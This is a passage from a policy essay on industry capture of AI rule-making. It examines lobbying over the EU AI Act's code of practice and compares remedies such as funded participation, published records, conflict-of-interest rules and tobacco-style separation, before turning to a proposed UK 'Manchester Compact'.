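The Commission answered that the providers were the code's main addressees. It had announced the workshops when it set up the process, and promised to share minutes with all participants. The AI Act also treats the groups differently. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others may support the process.

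It is reasonable to ask companies what they can carry out. If a draft requires a test that takes six months and companies release a new model every three months, the chairs would want to know. But a provider can use the same meeting to argue that the test is unnecessary, and people who only read the minutes afterwards cannot respond during the meeting.

The text changed in ways that suited companies. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider, and civil rights groups objected. The four risks that remained compulsory were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

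The chairs may have made the change for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and other parts of the AI Act deal with those uses. Comparing drafts cannot establish whether lobbying caused the change.

Other parts of the code are hard to reconcile with capture. Providers of the most capable models still have to assess serious risks, report incidents and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. Firms would presumably have objected less to rules they had written for themselves, but Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went well beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

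The EU case partly supports Mattli and Woods. Access favoured the companies, and so did at least one important change, yet demanding rules survived. Broad demand was fairly strong, since scientists, campaigners and copyright holders read the drafts closely and contested them. A forum with the same procedures but no readers outside the industry would be a cleaner test.

### Remedies and the conditions they address

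Reformers have tried at least five ways to make an open forum work better for people outside the industry.

| Remedy | Main condition it addresses |
|---|---|
| Funded participation | Closed access, and scarce outside information if the money also pays for research |
| Published meeting records | Weak oversight, and low salience if journalists use them |
| Comments that officials must answer with reasons | Closed access and weak oversight |
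| Conflict-of-interest rules | Scarce outside information, by showing which experts are independent |
| Separating industry from rule-making | Closed access, by stopping firms from taking most of the places |

**Funded participation** has increased attendance by officials from poorer countries at the Codex food standards commission, through a trust fund that two UN agencies have run since 2003. But the fund pays for government officials, so it does not offset the industry's lead among the observers. Travel money also does not help a group that has no evidence to present. Venturini and Meira want lasting, independent funding for the organisations and journalists who document harm from AI, which would address the shortage of outside information more directly than paying for travel.

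There is a stronger case that published records have changed behaviour, and the World Bank Inspection Panel is still the best example. The UN Dialogue is a smaller one. In June, the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft of the Dialogue's founding resolution that encouraged companies and other donors to pay for travel but did not require anyone to publish the contributions. The version that governments adopted in August required publication, and the UN has since named the donors. Anyone can now check whether an AI company is paying for its critics to travel, but this does not show whether the Dialogue will reach better conclusions.

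**Comments and reasons** have long been part of US rulemaking, and the evidence from it supports Mattli and Woods. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied 40 federal rules and about 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, more so when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Other commenters had no comparable effect, even though agencies had to give reasons for their rules. Some of the changes were probably improvements, since businesses may have pointed out more practical problems.

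**Conflict-of-interest rules** are common, but their effects are hard to measure. Candidates for the UN's 40-member scientific panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, though publication would help outsiders decide whose advice to check first. It also does not require disclosures from companies and campaigners who speak at the Dialogue. Nur Laiq, in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *ReGroup*, argues that the UN needs strict rules on transparency and conflicts of interest to keep its work with technology firms from becoming "institutional capture".

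A public body can also take charge of a private rule-maker. The International Accounting Standards Board was increasingly criticized for having no members from outside the commercial world. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, describes how governments responded by creating a state-controlled monitoring board. The new board strengthened oversight but gave savers and employees no seat, and Daugirdas gives no evidence that the accounting standards became better for the public.

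### Keeping the industry away from the drafting

Tobacco control goes much further than any of these remedies. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and to do so openly. Governments had good reason to be this strict, because company documents released through American lawsuits had revealed a long effort to undermine the WHO's work.

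The treaty's defenders can point to rules that the industry fought hard, such as the plain cigarette packs that Australia introduced in 2012 and many other countries have copied. Article 5.3 probably helped, but no one can separate its effect from that of public opinion, which had turned against smoking, or of well-organised and well-informed campaigners. Groups that track the industry still report interference in every country they examine.

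The WHO's members later argued over how far to extend this approach. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was giving the organisation more than any government except the United States, and had earmarked nearly all the money for projects it chose. Daugirdas reports that developing countries led the push for general rules on dealing with companies, foundations and NGOs, which the WHO adopted in 2016. Some richer countries preferred closer engagement and opposed strong safeguards. The final rules bar work with the tobacco and arms industries but allow it with most others, subject to checks. They have made the WHO's dependence on the Gates Foundation easier to see, but the foundation is still one of its largest funders.

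A complete ban on contact between officials and developers would suit AI poorly. Epidemiologists can study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but evaluators usually need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Officials who refused to speak to developers would lose information they cannot yet get elsewhere. Most governments also want their citizens to use AI but to stop smoking.

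A partial separation would be easier to copy. Developers could give evidence in public and answer questions about what is feasible, while people with no stake in the companies wrote the text. The EU came fairly close to this when it had independent chairs do the drafting. Its main lapse was letting providers meet the chairs separately. The OECD did nearly the opposite by filling the task force for the Hiroshima questionnaire mostly with companies.

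Governments can make such changes. Daugirdas cites an estimate that the share of international organisations giving private actors some form of access rose from 56% in 1990 to more than 90% two decades later, but stresses that states can withdraw this access. But authoritarian governments often dislike campaigners more than companies, so a rule that lets states decide whom to exclude could remove the industry's critics first. A safer rule would base restrictions on people's financial stake in the outcome and apply to everyone who has one.

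### The Manchester Compact

Britain will soon have to make some of these choices. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so it would represent more of the world than the G7. But like the G7, it has no permanent secretariat, and Britain has not yet decided who will write the compact, whether it will publish drafts, or how outsiders can comment. Britain could start disclosing its negotiators' meetings with AI companies now, before anyone has a draft to defend.
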